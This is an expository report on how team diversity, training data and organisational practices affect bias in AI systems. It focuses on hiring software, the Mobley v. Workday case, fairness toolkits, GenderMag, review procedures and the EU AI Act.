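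Some junior staff may not know where to take a concern. In the survey by Malik and colleagues, early-career practitioners were 52% of respondents but about 75% of those who were unsure what their organisation was doing about diversity and inclusion. Only about 14 people were unsure, so the difference could be due to chance. Early-career practitioners were also 61% of those who didn't know how their organisation checked whether its AI systems were inclusive, hardly more than their share of the sample.

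### Harm to older people

If lived experience helps people notice bias, a team of young data scientists should be worse at noticing harm to older people. Judging by their median age, perhaps 46% of American software developers are 40 or older, the age at which US law begins to protect workers from age discrimination. If five-person teams formed at random, only about one in 20 would have nobody of that age, but real teams don't form that way. A start-up founded by university friends, for example, may have nobody over 30. A 41-year-old engineer may also know little about what happens to job applicants in their sixties.

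AI models can favour youth regardless of who builds products with them. In an article for CSIRO, Bano and Zowghi (2026) describe a recruitment exercise they ran with Microsoft Copilot and OpenAI's GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired. The models received 300 candidate profiles for four software engineering jobs, recommended candidates, and produced images of the ones they preferred. Both models favoured men, especially for senior jobs, and the people in their images tended to be younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

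The images suggest that the models associated software engineering with youth. They don't show that the models rejected older candidates, because a model could choose a 55-year-old and still draw a 30-year-old. Bano and Zowghi attribute the pattern to training material reflecting a society that links innovation with youth. In a separate review of reported AI incidents, they found that almost half involved diversity or inclusion, and that age, racial and gender discrimination were among the most prominent problems.

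A hiring model can treat older people worse even without their dates of birth, because graduation year, length of work history and old software listed on a résumé can all indicate age. Suppose a young company trains a model to find people who resemble its best current employees, none of whom has worked for more than 12 years. The model may give lower scores to applicants with 25 years of experience, even though nobody programmed it to. A young team might not think to check for this, since long experience sounds like an advantage.

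The best-known legal case about age and hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023, saying that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and been rejected every time. As Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this.

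A long run of rejections is weak evidence of bias, because the chance of an offer varies a great deal between people and jobs. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who said that employers received more than 356 million applications through the system in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If Mobley had that average chance each time, independently, the odds against 100 straight rejections would be more than 2,000 to 1. But someone with a 2% chance at each job would be rejected 100 times in a row 13% of the time. The plaintiffs need to compare how the software treated older and younger applicants with similar qualifications.

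Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the plaintiffs argue disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. In May 2025 she let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a collective. This preliminary step had a low burden of proof, and courts examine the evidence more closely later (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law, according to HR Dive.

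More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's attempt on 10 November to break it up. Workday argues there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of them. It says only 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had turned on one of the disputed features, while nearly 500 had not, and that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from both groups. The court will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027 and has not decided whether the software discriminates.

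Workday's comparison is weaker than it looks. People who join a lawsuit about rejection have usually been rejected, so their accounts would look similar for both kinds of employer even if the software made rejection more likely. A proper comparison would need data on all applicants, including those who were hired.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over contains no ages. If that is right, no team, young or old, could find age bias from those records alone. The team would have to estimate ages, perhaps from graduation years, or submit matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent age. Workday said in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that it rigorously tests its products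 for harm to protected groups.

The reported arguments concern data, settings and employers' decisions, not the ages of the engineers who built the software. Even a finding of discrimination would not show that older engineers would have prevented it.

### Fewer junior jobs

Companies may soon employ fewer young people to build AI systems, whatever they could contribute. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to study jobs in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as programming and customer service. In these jobs, employment fell among workers aged 22 to 25 relative to people of the same age in other work, but held steady among experienced workers.

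Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), puts the gap at 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the most exposed jobs and grew by about 10% in the least exposed. Their employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the least exposed jobs rather than losses in the most exposed. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

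Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs or adjust for exposure to higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

However, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Both results could be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a different kind of job. They would then not count as unemployed, even though they wouldn't be building models.

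Job advertisements show the same trend as the payroll data, but the change is modest. In *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries where AI use is widespread, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

None of these figures covers data scientists alone. If data science follows the general pattern, a company that relies on new recruits to improve its fairness work will have fewer recruits each year.

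### When AI agents write the code

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and correcting the errors. When agents write most of a model's code, people describe what they want and review the result instead of making every choice themselves.

Some choices may then go undiscussed. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to predict which patients need extra care, and the agent predicts spending instead because the records have no column for need. This repeats the mistake of the earlier health-care algorithm, but the code runs and predicts spending accurately. A reviewer has to ask whether spending is the right thing to predict, because checking the code for errors won't reveal the problem.

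Agents could also make the same mistake in many places. Suppose ten hospitals each employ a different team, and each team independently has a 30% chance of choosing spending. On average, three hospitals will have the fault, and there is only a 3% chance that none will. If all ten use the same agent and it always makes the same choice, the average is still three, but there is a 70% chance that none of them has the fault and a 30% chance that all of them do. If they all have it, no hospital has a different model that would make the fault stand out. However, once somebody finds the fault, the agent's developer may be able to fix it for everyone.

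The characters that GPT-5.4 played for Alexander and colleagues often all made the same choice, which suggests that one model's choices can be very uniform. Real agents don't always repeat themselves so exactly. Still, a company that asks several copies of one model to review a system should not count them as independent reviewers.

Reviewers may also have less time for each decision. A data scientist who spends ten hours a week reviewing 20 changes has half an hour for each, but would have only six minutes if agents produced 100 changes a week and the reviewing hours stayed the same. Agents can save reviewers some time by automatically measuring errors for every group, provided someone tells them to and the data records who belongs to each group.

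Bano and Zowghi asked chatbots to choose candidates, not to build a model, so they didn't test whether agents build more or less biased models than people. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving agents the maths-score task that Cowgill and colleagues gave to engineers. An agent could build hundreds of models from the same biased sample. Researchers could then show the models to reviewers of different ages and levels of experience, and see who noticed that the models underrated women. With about 175 reviewers in each of two age groups, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations between the groups.

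Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers lost ground in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, which textbooks can teach, while employment of experienced workers grew in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. The formulas for measuring fairness are codified, so agents can learn them as easily as graduates can. Knowing that a hospital's spending records leave out people who never got an appointment is closer to tacit knowledge. This suggests that people with long experience of the field, or of being badly served by it, will have an advantage in reviewing agents' work that a recent degree doesn't provide.

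But many experienced reviewers learned to distrust data as beginners, by building models that failed. Irwin and Brown report figures from researchers who warn that young workers may lose the chance to gain such experience as AI takes over routine tasks. If a company stops hiring junior data scientists because agents can do their work, in ten years it may have few people who can check what the agents build.

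## Practices that help organisations find and fix bias

A company has to check its models with the staff it has now, rather than wait for a more experienced or more diverse one. It can change how those staff work, for example by paying for better data or deciding in advance which test result will stop a release.

### Better data and the time to collect it

Before training a model, a data scientist can count how many people from each group are in the data and compare that with the people the model will be used to assess. Filling the gaps may take weeks of work, which a manager has to agree to fund. The randomised experiment by Cowgill and colleagues is unusually good evidence that this reduces bias.

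Reweighting existing records is cheaper than collecting new ones, but it adds no new information. Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 past applicants, only 50 of them women, and women make up 20% of the people who apply now. Counting each woman 4.75 times raises their share of the data to 20%, but the model still learns about women from only 50 people. If five of them took a career break, those five will largely determine how the model treats every woman who took one. Adding records of another 190 women would also raise their share to about 20%, and the model would have nearly five times as many women to learn from.

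Testing also requires the extra records. If the model selects about half of qualified women, testing it on 50 of them gives a margin of error of 14 percentage points, which falls to 6 points with 240.

More data won't correct prejudiced labels, such as the managers' ratings of mothers. Before the firm buys more data, someone who knows how the records were made should check the labels.

### Questions that help people anticipate harm

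Some faults are easier to prevent than to repair, so many companies ask teams to think about harm before they build anything. Teams may answer a fixed checklist of questions or write an impact assessment, a longer document that sets out whom the system will affect, how it could hurt them and what the company will do about it. The people who design the system have to answer the questions themselves, because a compliance officer working alone can't change the design. Both methods fail when a team copies its answers from the last project.

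*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that actively prompts people to consider possible harms, inside the program where they write instructions for a language model. It shows news reports about systems that went wrong and resemble the one they are building. It also uses a language model to suggest who might use the new system, whom it might affect and how it could harm them. Users can edit the suggestions and add their own.

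The evaluation involved 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. They first had ten minutes to list possible harms from an email summariser. They then examined a different system using either Farsight, a simpler version of Farsight, or a document combining existing guides. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. After using Farsight, people named on average between two and three more harms than they had at the start.

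This is good evidence that a tool can prompt people to think of more harms, at least for an hour or so. But the participants didn't have to fix anything, and listing 15 harms instead of 12 doesn't make a product safer until the team acts on at least one of them.

GenderMag, short for Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier, is a method for inspecting what users see on the screen. It covers five ways people differ when they use software: their attitude to risk, confidence with computers, reasons for using technology, how much information they gather before acting, and whether they learn by following a process or by tinkering. Three invented users, or personas, represent different combinations. "Abi" avoids risk, has less confidence than her peers and reads everything first. "Tim" is the opposite, and "Pat" is a mixture.

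The method concerns these styles rather than gender itself, but the two are related. In one sample, 67% of women and 43% of men were more like Abi than Tim. *Engineering Gender-Inclusivity into Software* (2019) reports that developers who don't use the method tend to design for Tim and overlook Abi.

In a GenderMag session, one person operates the software, another takes notes and a third keeps the discussion moving. The team picks a task and, at each step, considers whether Abi would have that step's goal in mind, take the right action and know afterwards that it had worked. If the answer is "no" or "maybe" because of one of her five styles, the team records a fault.

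Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2025), in *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, followed three teams that used the method on their own AI products. The teams found 83 faults and fixed 47. The most common kind, with 27 cases, was output that Abi would struggle to interpret. One team was designing an irrigation tool for vineyards and realised that a farmer like Abi might see no reason to study its soil moisture graphs, so it added a tap symbol at the point where the field would need water.

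The teams found 54 faults in the first five sessions, but nobody considered that Abi might not believe the AI. One team noticed this and suggested examining two cases at each step, one in which Abi trusts the output and one in which she doubts it. With this change, a team that predicted frost damage to grapes found that a farmer who doubted the prediction had no next step to take. "The assumption is that you believe me," one member said. A list of questions helps people notice the problems its writers thought of, so teams need to be able to change the list.

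These 83 faults are predictions about an imaginary user. The researchers also took part in the sessions that found them, so a team working alone might find fewer. All three teams examined their products only from Abi's point of view, to save time.

Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) tested one of the products with real users in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*. In the study, 69 people without AI training watched an AI play a game similar to noughts and crosses. The researchers randomly assigned each session to the original version or the one that the team had revised after using GenderMag. People who used the revised version understood the AI's reasoning better. Women's median score for understanding was 44 points below men's with the original version and 24 points below with the revised one, so the gap was 45% smaller.

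That reduction is uncertain. Hamid and colleagues showed that women scored significantly higher with the revised version than with the original, but this does not establish that the gap between women and men shrank. Only 36 women and 28 men could be compared in this way. Judging by the spread of the women's scores, the 20-point change in the gap has a margin of error of at least 37 points.

The revision may also have done some harm. It added a list of the AI's top five options from its previous turn, and many people relied on this list to predict the next move. For one move, 20 of the 34 people with the original version predicted correctly, compared with 8 of the 35 with the revised version. Over the whole session, the revised group's predictions were slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance. A team that makes a product easier to understand should also check whether people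 trust it too much.

*Empower Diversity in AI Development*, an opinion article by Werder, Cao and colleagues, recommends GenderMag for finding gender biases in AI systems. GenderMag examines a system's user interface, not its training data or decisions, so it would not reveal that a hiring model underrates women. Job applicants never see that model's interface, but recruiters do, and a clearer one might help them notice a doubtful score.

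Companies can adapt the method to traits other than gender. Mendez, Letaw and colleagues (2019) generalised the procedure in *From GenderMag to InclusiveMag*, and eight teams used it to create methods for eight poorly served groups. *Apply-&lt;x&gt;Mag* (2026) presents a single tool to support many such methods.

### Fairness toolkits

Data scientists can measure a trained model's errors for each group with a fairness toolkit, a software package that is usually free. IBM's AI Fairness 360 offers 70 measures of fairness and ten techniques for reducing bias, according to *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025). Some techniques change the training data, others change how the model learns, and others adjust its decisions afterwards. Adjusting decisions might involve setting a lower pass mark for one group, which can amount to discrimination.

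In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) studied how toolkits affect the way people work. They gave 30 practitioners a model to develop and asked them to explain what they would do. Twenty already knew one of two popular toolkits. The other ten did one task, received a tutorial on a toolkit and then did a second task.

Fairness toolkits made participants more aware of formal fairness methods and more likely to use them. They did not lead participants to think more about harms the calculations leave out, or about whether the system should be built. Some participants considered the matter settled once a system passed a test. People also used the same toolkit differently depending on their training and their employer's incentives.

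Only about ten people took part both before and after the tutorial, and an hour of questions about harm may have influenced their second attempt. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and many wanted to learn about the subject. If they didn't look beyond the software's measures, less interested colleagues seem unlikely to do so.

When a toolkit offers dozens of measures, box-ticking is easy because a team can pick its measure after seeing the results. If an unfair model has a 20% chance of passing each of ten unrelated measures, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of passing at least one. Real measures overlap, which lowers the figure, but the remedy is still to choose the measure before the test and write down why. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents another toolkit, warns that misuse can produce "a flawed certification of algorithmic fairness".

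Developers may also disagree about what to look for. *Harmful Impacts of ML*, based on interviews with 30 developers, reports that they shared no common standard for which harms to worry about or how to deal with them. Toolkits can't resolve these differences. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* describes research on 27 AI ethics toolkits, most of which ignored wider social and organisational factors.

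A company must also get people to use the software. In *From Expectation to Habit* (2024), Voria, Lambiase and colleagues surveyed 181 people with software experience, giving priority to those who knew about fairness toolkits. People who expected a toolkit to work well were more likely to intend to use one, but habit best predicted how often they did. Age, gender and experience made no significant difference to these relationships, so the study gives employers little reason to expect younger staff to take up the tools more readily.

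The result for habit is partly circular, since people who use a tool often are likely to say that using it is a habit. Still, a company can create the habit by running the fairness test automatically whenever someone changes the model. Organisational support did not significantly predict use, though a modest effect is still possible.

### Paying affected people to take part

Many people affected by an AI system never use it. In 2020, for example, the United Kingdom's exam regulator used an algorithm to determine students' A-level grades. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* calls people in the students' position "impacted non-users". The term also covers job applicants whose résumés an employer screens with AI.

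Guidance from a non-profit organisation that works with large technology companies treats participation as labour that companies should recognise. It also recommends setting aside time and money for the work, and starting before development begins. For example, a project lead might pay a dozen job applicants to describe how they present their careers and what has gone wrong in past applications. Someone who can change the design has to attend, or the team will receive the applicants' advice only as a summary, which it can easily ignore.

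If a company invites people at random, a small group can easily miss a rare problem. Ten applicants chosen at random have a 65% chance of including someone who has met a problem that affects 10% of applicants, but only a 10% chance if the problem affects 1%. A company worried about applicants who use screen readers should therefore recruit several of them deliberately. A small group can reveal a problem but not how common it is, so the team still has to measure that.

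Partnership on AI drew on nearly 70 interviews with practitioners and researchers. The interviews are a good source of advice about how consultation goes wrong. For example, a company may ask marginalised people for help but keep all the power to decide. The interviews don't show how much consultation reduces a model's errors.

### The power to delay a release

A review before release works only if the reviewer can block the release. The reviewer should be someone senior who doesn't lose a bonus when a launch is delayed, which usually excludes the product manager. The team gives this person the error rates for each group, a list of unresolved concerns and the rule it agreed on before testing. A more senior executive who overrules the reviewer should record the reason and sign it.

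Reviews often happen too late. A reviewer who first sees the system a week before launch can block it only at great expense, and fixing a fault in the target variable would mean starting again. It makes more sense to hold a short review when the team has chosen what to predict and a full one before release.

Junior staff need a way to reach the reviewer without going through their own manager. A shared log can record each concern, the deadline for a reply, and the decision. Boufaied and colleagues found that some companies keep no official record of fairness requirements, so even a log would be a change for them.

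Anonymity offers little protection in a small team, because colleagues can often guess who wrote a complaint. It may be safer to require everyone to write down at least one concern before each review. Objectors then don't stand out, and the first person to speak can't influence which concerns the others raise. Some people will invent trivial concerns to meet the requirement, which wastes a little of the reviewer's time.

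Interviews with ethics workers and engineers show why staff need such a route for raising concerns, but not how many more faults a review would fix. A company could find out by comparing the number of concerns staff raise, and the number that lead to a change, in the year before and the year after it introduces the review.

### Outside audits, bounties and monitoring

An outside auditor can test a system without worrying about being promoted at the company that built it. Companies improved their face-analysis products after Buolamwini and Gebru published the products' error rates, which suggests that publicity matters as well as measurement. An auditor has less influence if the company pays them and chooses what data they see. An audit also covers only one version of a model, and the company may change the model the following month.

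A bias bounty is a reward for outsiders who report unfair behaviour, modelled on the payments that companies offer for finding security flaws. The company publishes rules, gives people a way to test the system, and has staff confirm and rank the reports. Bounties can bring in people with experience that the team lacks, but the reward determines what they look for. A tester who spends 20 hours looking for a subtle fault, with a 10% chance of winning £2,000, can expect £10 an hour, so most people will earn more by reporting several obvious faults. A company can encourage harder searches by paying more for faults that affect the groups it has tested least, and by paying for careful searches that find nothing.

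Someone inside the company has to keep checking the system for bias after release, because applicants, jobs and models all change. The usual method is to compare selection rates for each group every month, separately for each kind of job. But if a firm makes four comparisons a month, and each has a 5% chance of flagging a fair model, it will get 2.4 false alarms a year on average, and staff may soon start to ignore all alarms.

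The firm could instead respond only when the same gap appears in the same direction two months in a row. That would reduce false alarms to about one every 17 years, if chance differences in one month don't affect the next. But it would delay the response to a real fault by at least a month and miss some smaller faults. A firm might use the stricter rule for stopping the system and the looser one for asking a data scientist to investigate.

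### Ownership and what start-ups gave up

All this work competes with other tasks, so each part of it needs a named owner with time set aside, and a deputy who takes over if the owner leaves. Partnership on AI interviewed workers from minority groups and found that the effort to make workplaces more inclusive fell mostly on them, usually without professional reward. A company that gives fairness work to its only Black data scientist as an unpaid extra is likely to repeat this.

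Rewards can backfire. An owner whose bonus depends on receiving few complaints has a reason to make complaining difficult. A bonus for prompt, confirmed repairs is better, though it gives the owner a reason to favour easy ones.

Some companies have made sacrifices to follow their ethical principles. Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed AI start-ups between January and March 2021 for *Ethical AI Development*, a Brookings Institution working paper. Of the 160 firms in their main table, 93 had a set of ethical AI principles. The researchers asked those firms what they had done because of their principles.

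| Action | Firms | Share of all 160 | Share of the 93 with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned down business | 37 | 23% | 40% |
| Stopped using some training data | 33 | 21% | 35% |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 6% | 11% |

More than half of the firms with principles had taken at least one of these steps. Turning away a customer is a serious loss for a young company, so the principles did influence decisions at many of these firms. But nearly half reported taking none of the steps, either because they had never faced a hard choice or because they had put the business ahead of their principles.

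The costs may have had little to do with bias, because ethical principles also cover privacy and the use of AI by armies or police forces. Firms that had dealt with the European Union's privacy law were 18 percentage points more likely to have dropped training data, which suggests that privacy was often the reason. Dropping data can even make bias harder to find, if the firm deletes the gender or ethnicity records it needs to test for it.

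More of the start-ups had also hired a woman or a member of a minority as a programmer (69%) than had considered diversity when choosing training data (46%). Judging by the experiment on maths scores, the second step would probably have reduced bias more.

Outside pressure may help. Start-ups that shared data with a large technology firm were 23 percentage points more likely than other start-ups to have turned down business because of their principles. The large firms may have insisted on higher standards or preferred partners that already had them. Only 6% of the companies contacted took part, and founders or executives described their own conduct, so the true share of start-ups that have turned down business for this reason is probably lower than reported.

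### Six people build a résumé-screening model

Suppose a firm asks a team of six to build a model that selects job applicants for interview. The team consists of a project lead, a senior and a junior data scientist, a software engineer, a tester and a recruiter. The firm's HR director, who is not on the team, decides whether to release the model.

| Stage | Who does it | What must exist before the next stage |
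|---|---|---|
| Choose what to predict | Recruiter and senior data scientist | Written criteria for a qualified applicant, approved by the HR director |
| Check the data | Junior data scientist, with a budget from the project lead | A count of résumés by group and a plan to fill the gaps |
| Anticipate harm | All six, each writing alone before they meet | A list of harms, each with a test or a named owner |
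| Consult applicants | Project lead and senior data scientist | Notes from 12 paid applicants, with the team's answer to each point |
| Build | Data scientists and software engineer | A working model, and a GenderMag session on the recruiters' screen |
| Test | Tester | Results for each group, on résumés the data scientists haven't seen |
| Decide | HR director | A signed decision |
| Monitor | Senior data scientist, with the tester as deputy | Monthly results, sent to the HR director |

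Two recruiters from another department judge each résumé against the written criteria, without seeing the applicant's name. The team doesn't use managers' ratings of past recruits, because its recruiter knows they are unreliable. Applicants can state their gender on a voluntary form, which the team gives to the tester but doesn't feed into the model.

Before testing, the team and the HR director agree on two conditions for release. First, the model must select similar shares of qualified men and qualified women, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference lying entirely between −10 and +10 percentage points. Second, women's overall selection rate must be at least 80% of men's.

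| | First test | Same résumés after a repair | New résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men selected | 112 of 160 (70%) | 108 of 160 (67.5%) | 272 of 400 (68%) |
| Qualified women selected | 66 of 120 (55%) | 78 of 120 (65%) | 198 of 300 (66%) |
| Gap, in percentage points | 15 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 95% confidence interval | 4 to 26 | −9 to 14 | −5 to 9 |
| Women's selection rate as a share of men's | 69% | 80% | 81% |
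| Result | Blocked | Blocked | Released |

The model fails both conditions in the first test. The junior data scientist reads the résumés of the qualified women it rejected and finds that many had taken a career break, as one of the paid applicants had warned. The training data contained few people with career breaks, so the project lead pays for more of their résumés and the data scientists retrain the model.

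The gap then falls to 2.5 points, but the rule still blocks release because the true gap could be as large as 14 points. The team also used these résumés to find the fault, so the repair may work better on them than on others. The tester therefore asks for 2,000 new résumés. The two recruiters each judge all of them, at three minutes per résumé, which takes 200 hours in total. The model passes the test on the new résumés.

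Many firms would have used a simpler rule and blocked the model only if the gap was statistically significant. Under that rule, a biased model is more likely to pass if it is tested on too few people. With just 20 qualified people of each gender, the margin of error would be about 30 points, so even the original 15-point gap would have passed.

A stricter limit would cost more to test. To show that a gap of 2 points is really below 5, the team would need about 1,900 qualified people of each gender, or around 11,000 résumés in all. The firm has to decide how large a gap it can tolerate and how much to spend on ruling out a larger one. It would also need separate tests for ethnicity, age and disability, which this example leaves out.

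The recruiters who judged the résumés could share a prejudice, and no calculation based on their judgements would reveal it. So for the first year, the firm also interviews a random 5% of the applicants the model rejects. If the interviewers find many more good candidates among the rejected women than among the rejected men, the HR director suspends the model and recruiters go back to reading every résumé.

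## Hiring, retention and the law

A company can change the makeup of its team by hiring different people or keeping more of those it has. Either may be worth doing for the employees' sake even if it does not change the company's models, so evidence that a workplace has become fairer is not evidence that its AI has become fairer.

### Why people leave AI teams

A company's diversity depends on who leaves as well as who is hired, though companies often blame a lack of diversity on a shortage of candidates. Suppose a company hires 30 women and 70 men a year, and that 15% of its women and 10% of its men leave each year. The workforce will settle at 200 women and 700 men, because 30 women and 70 men will then leave each year. Women will be 30% of the people hired but only 22% of the staff. To raise their share of staff to 30%, the company could either hire 39 women for every 61 men or keep women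 as long as it keeps men.

If the company forms five-person teams at random, 28% of the teams will have no women when women make up 22% of staff, and 17% will have none when women make up 30%. Women who leave sooner are also less likely to reach senior jobs where they could delay a release.

Brown (2022) studied such departures for Partnership on AI in *After the Offer*, interviewing more than 40 people, mostly between autumn 2020 and spring 2021. The interviewees were members of minority groups who worked on AI teams, managers of AI teams, and people who worked on diversity in technology companies.

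The workers said they left or wanted to leave mainly because of a hostile workplace, prejudice, and too little room to grow. One said colleagues had taken credit for their work, whereas managers on their next team named every contributor in each presentation. Another said it took a manager three meetings with a business partner to realise how sexist the partner was. A third left partly because the organisation expected them to pick a single role and they could no longer work across disciplines.

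Many had gone into AI to do good, and were disappointed when their employers did not act on the values they advertised. This may affect bias, because the people who care most about harm could be the first to leave a company that ignores it.

The interviews show how people explain their departures, but not how common each reason is. The participants were volunteers, some had not left, and Brown had no comparison group of white men, who may also leave because of bad managers. DeepMind, an AI company, helped pay for the work. Brown also cites a 2017 Kapor Center study of people who had left technology jobs. Of these, 37% gave unfairness as their main reason, and 30% of the Black, Latina and Indigenous women said their employer had passed them over for promotion. That study is nearly ten years old and covers technology as a whole.

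Brown recommends more diverse leadership, training that covers specific groups and the AI work itself, and support for employee resource groups (networks of staff who share a background). Every participant who mentioned these networks praised them, but Brown warns that they "will not necessarily make an organization's AI or tech more inclusive". Elsewhere, Brown writes that more inclusive organisations design AI for a wider population, but the interviews did not test this.

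### Unequal experience at work

A larger survey, *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025), gives a rough idea of how experiences differ between groups. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 1,260 AI professionals responded, 796 of whom completed the survey. Just over half of those 796 worked or studied at universities.

Most answers were favourable, and 66% of respondents had never thought about leaving their employer over diversity or inclusion. But 152 people (19%) had thought about it at least several times a year. The published counts imply rates of about 15% among men and 21% among everyone else, a difference that was not quite statistically significant in the survey's own test (p = 0.058). Disabled people thought about leaving significantly more often than others.

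The survey also covered microaggressions, which are small slights or insults, often unintended. The next table shows the share of each group who had experienced them, calculated from the published counts.

| Group | Share of the group | Share of everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Women and other gender minorities | 56% | 30% |
| Sexual minorities | 73% | 42% |
| People with a disability or chronic condition | 65% | 46% |
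| Racial and ethnic minorities, not counting East and South Asians | 45% | 50% |

The first row includes 43 people who did not state their gender, because the survey appears to have counted everyone except men as the minority.

Part of these gaps comes from the wording of the survey question, which was whether people experienced microaggressions because they belonged to an underrepresented group. A man who doesn't think of himself as underrepresented would naturally answer "never", even if his colleagues were rude to him.

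When Abdulsalam and colleagues compared people of the same gender, racial minorities reported worse experiences at work, and the difference was clearest among women. The sample explains much of why the last row appears to show no difference by race. Women were 61% of respondents, compared with about 22% of the field, and they outnumbered men two to one among the white, East Asian and South Asian respondents. These respondents' experiences as women raised the figure for "everyone else".

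The results for disabled people are the most relevant to who can point out a fault, because someone who hides a disability can't easily say that a design fails people who have it. Of the 92 people who reported a disability or chronic condition, 46% did not feel comfortable discussing physical or cognitive difficulties with their employer, and 41% were not confident that they could ask for adjustments without harming their careers. The deaf colleague at the Brazilian software company changed a product because the team knew the colleague was deaf and listened.

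The survey can't show how common these experiences are across the profession. Abdulsalam and colleagues distributed it mainly through groups such as Women in Machine Learning, Black in AI and Queer in AI, whose members may have more reason to answer. They also asked only about a current employer or one from the past year, which leaves out most people who have left the field. They did not ask about the models respondents built.

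### Where the ethics jobs went

Some companies have employed specialists to look for harm, so that the job doesn't fall on whichever engineer happens to care. Donig reports in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that such ethics-centred roles fell from 58% of "responsible technology" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical roles focused on compliance grew to 66%. Donig is a research fellow at All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that runs a job board for the field.

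The underlying research covers more than 5,700 job postings, according to Donig's *Introducing the Responsible Technology Workforce Series*. The ethics-centred group includes AI ethicists, algorithm auditors and diversity specialists, so some of the fall may reflect cuts to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) departments, whose staff seldom build models. Michigan Public's *Corporate America's retreat from DEI has eliminated thousands of jobs* (2025) describes those cuts.

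The 58% and the 8% are shares, so they don't show how many jobs there were. If the field had grown from 1,000 advertised jobs to 7,250, it would have had 580 ethics-centred jobs in both years. It is also hard to tell which jobs the 66% includes. In *The State of Responsible, Ethical, and Public Interest Tech Jobs*, a separate analysis of 847 AI postings, Donig puts compliance jobs in one category and jobs that involve writing code in another.

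Broader data suggest that much of the work has moved into other jobs. *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Rathinam and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.46 million American postings for AI-related jobs. The share that asked for skills in ethics or governance rose from about 6% in 2018 to about 10% in 2023. Many of the postings that asked for these skills were for ordinary data scientists, computing managers and financial specialists. But the keywords used to identify the skills included privacy, compliance and risk management, so a bank's posting for someone who knew privacy law would count even if the job had nothing to do with bias.

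Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) searched more narrowly, for phrases such as "responsible AI" and "AI ethics", and got a much smaller figure, 0.9% of AI postings across 22 countries in 2025, up from almost none in 2019. Countries with stricter AI laws did not have a higher share, which is some evidence that regulation alone does not create these jobs.

The work is probably still being done, then, but the people who do it may have less freedom to question a project. A compliance specialist checks a hiring model against a list of requirements, and may never be asked whether managers' ratings were a sensible thing to predict. Donig says the remaining ethics jobs are increasingly temporary advisory contracts with no power over how a company builds its systems. But a specialist inside an engineering team may see a fault months before an outside ethicist would. Job advertisements can't show which arrangement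 fixes more faults.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets binding rules on data but only encourages diverse teams. The Act classifies software that selects job applicants as "high-risk". Article 10 requires suppliers of such systems to use sufficiently representative data, look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them.

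Suppliers don't have to comply with this yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, it postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

Another amendment, Article 4a, is already in force and makes bias easier to measure. It lets companies process specially protected data, such as ethnicity, health or sexual orientation, but only where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*). The earlier rule covered only suppliers of high-risk systems. The new one also covers other AI systems and the organisations that use them, according to *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026),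 a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The change removes a legal obstacle for the many practitioners who lack demographic data, but applicants can still decline to give their details.

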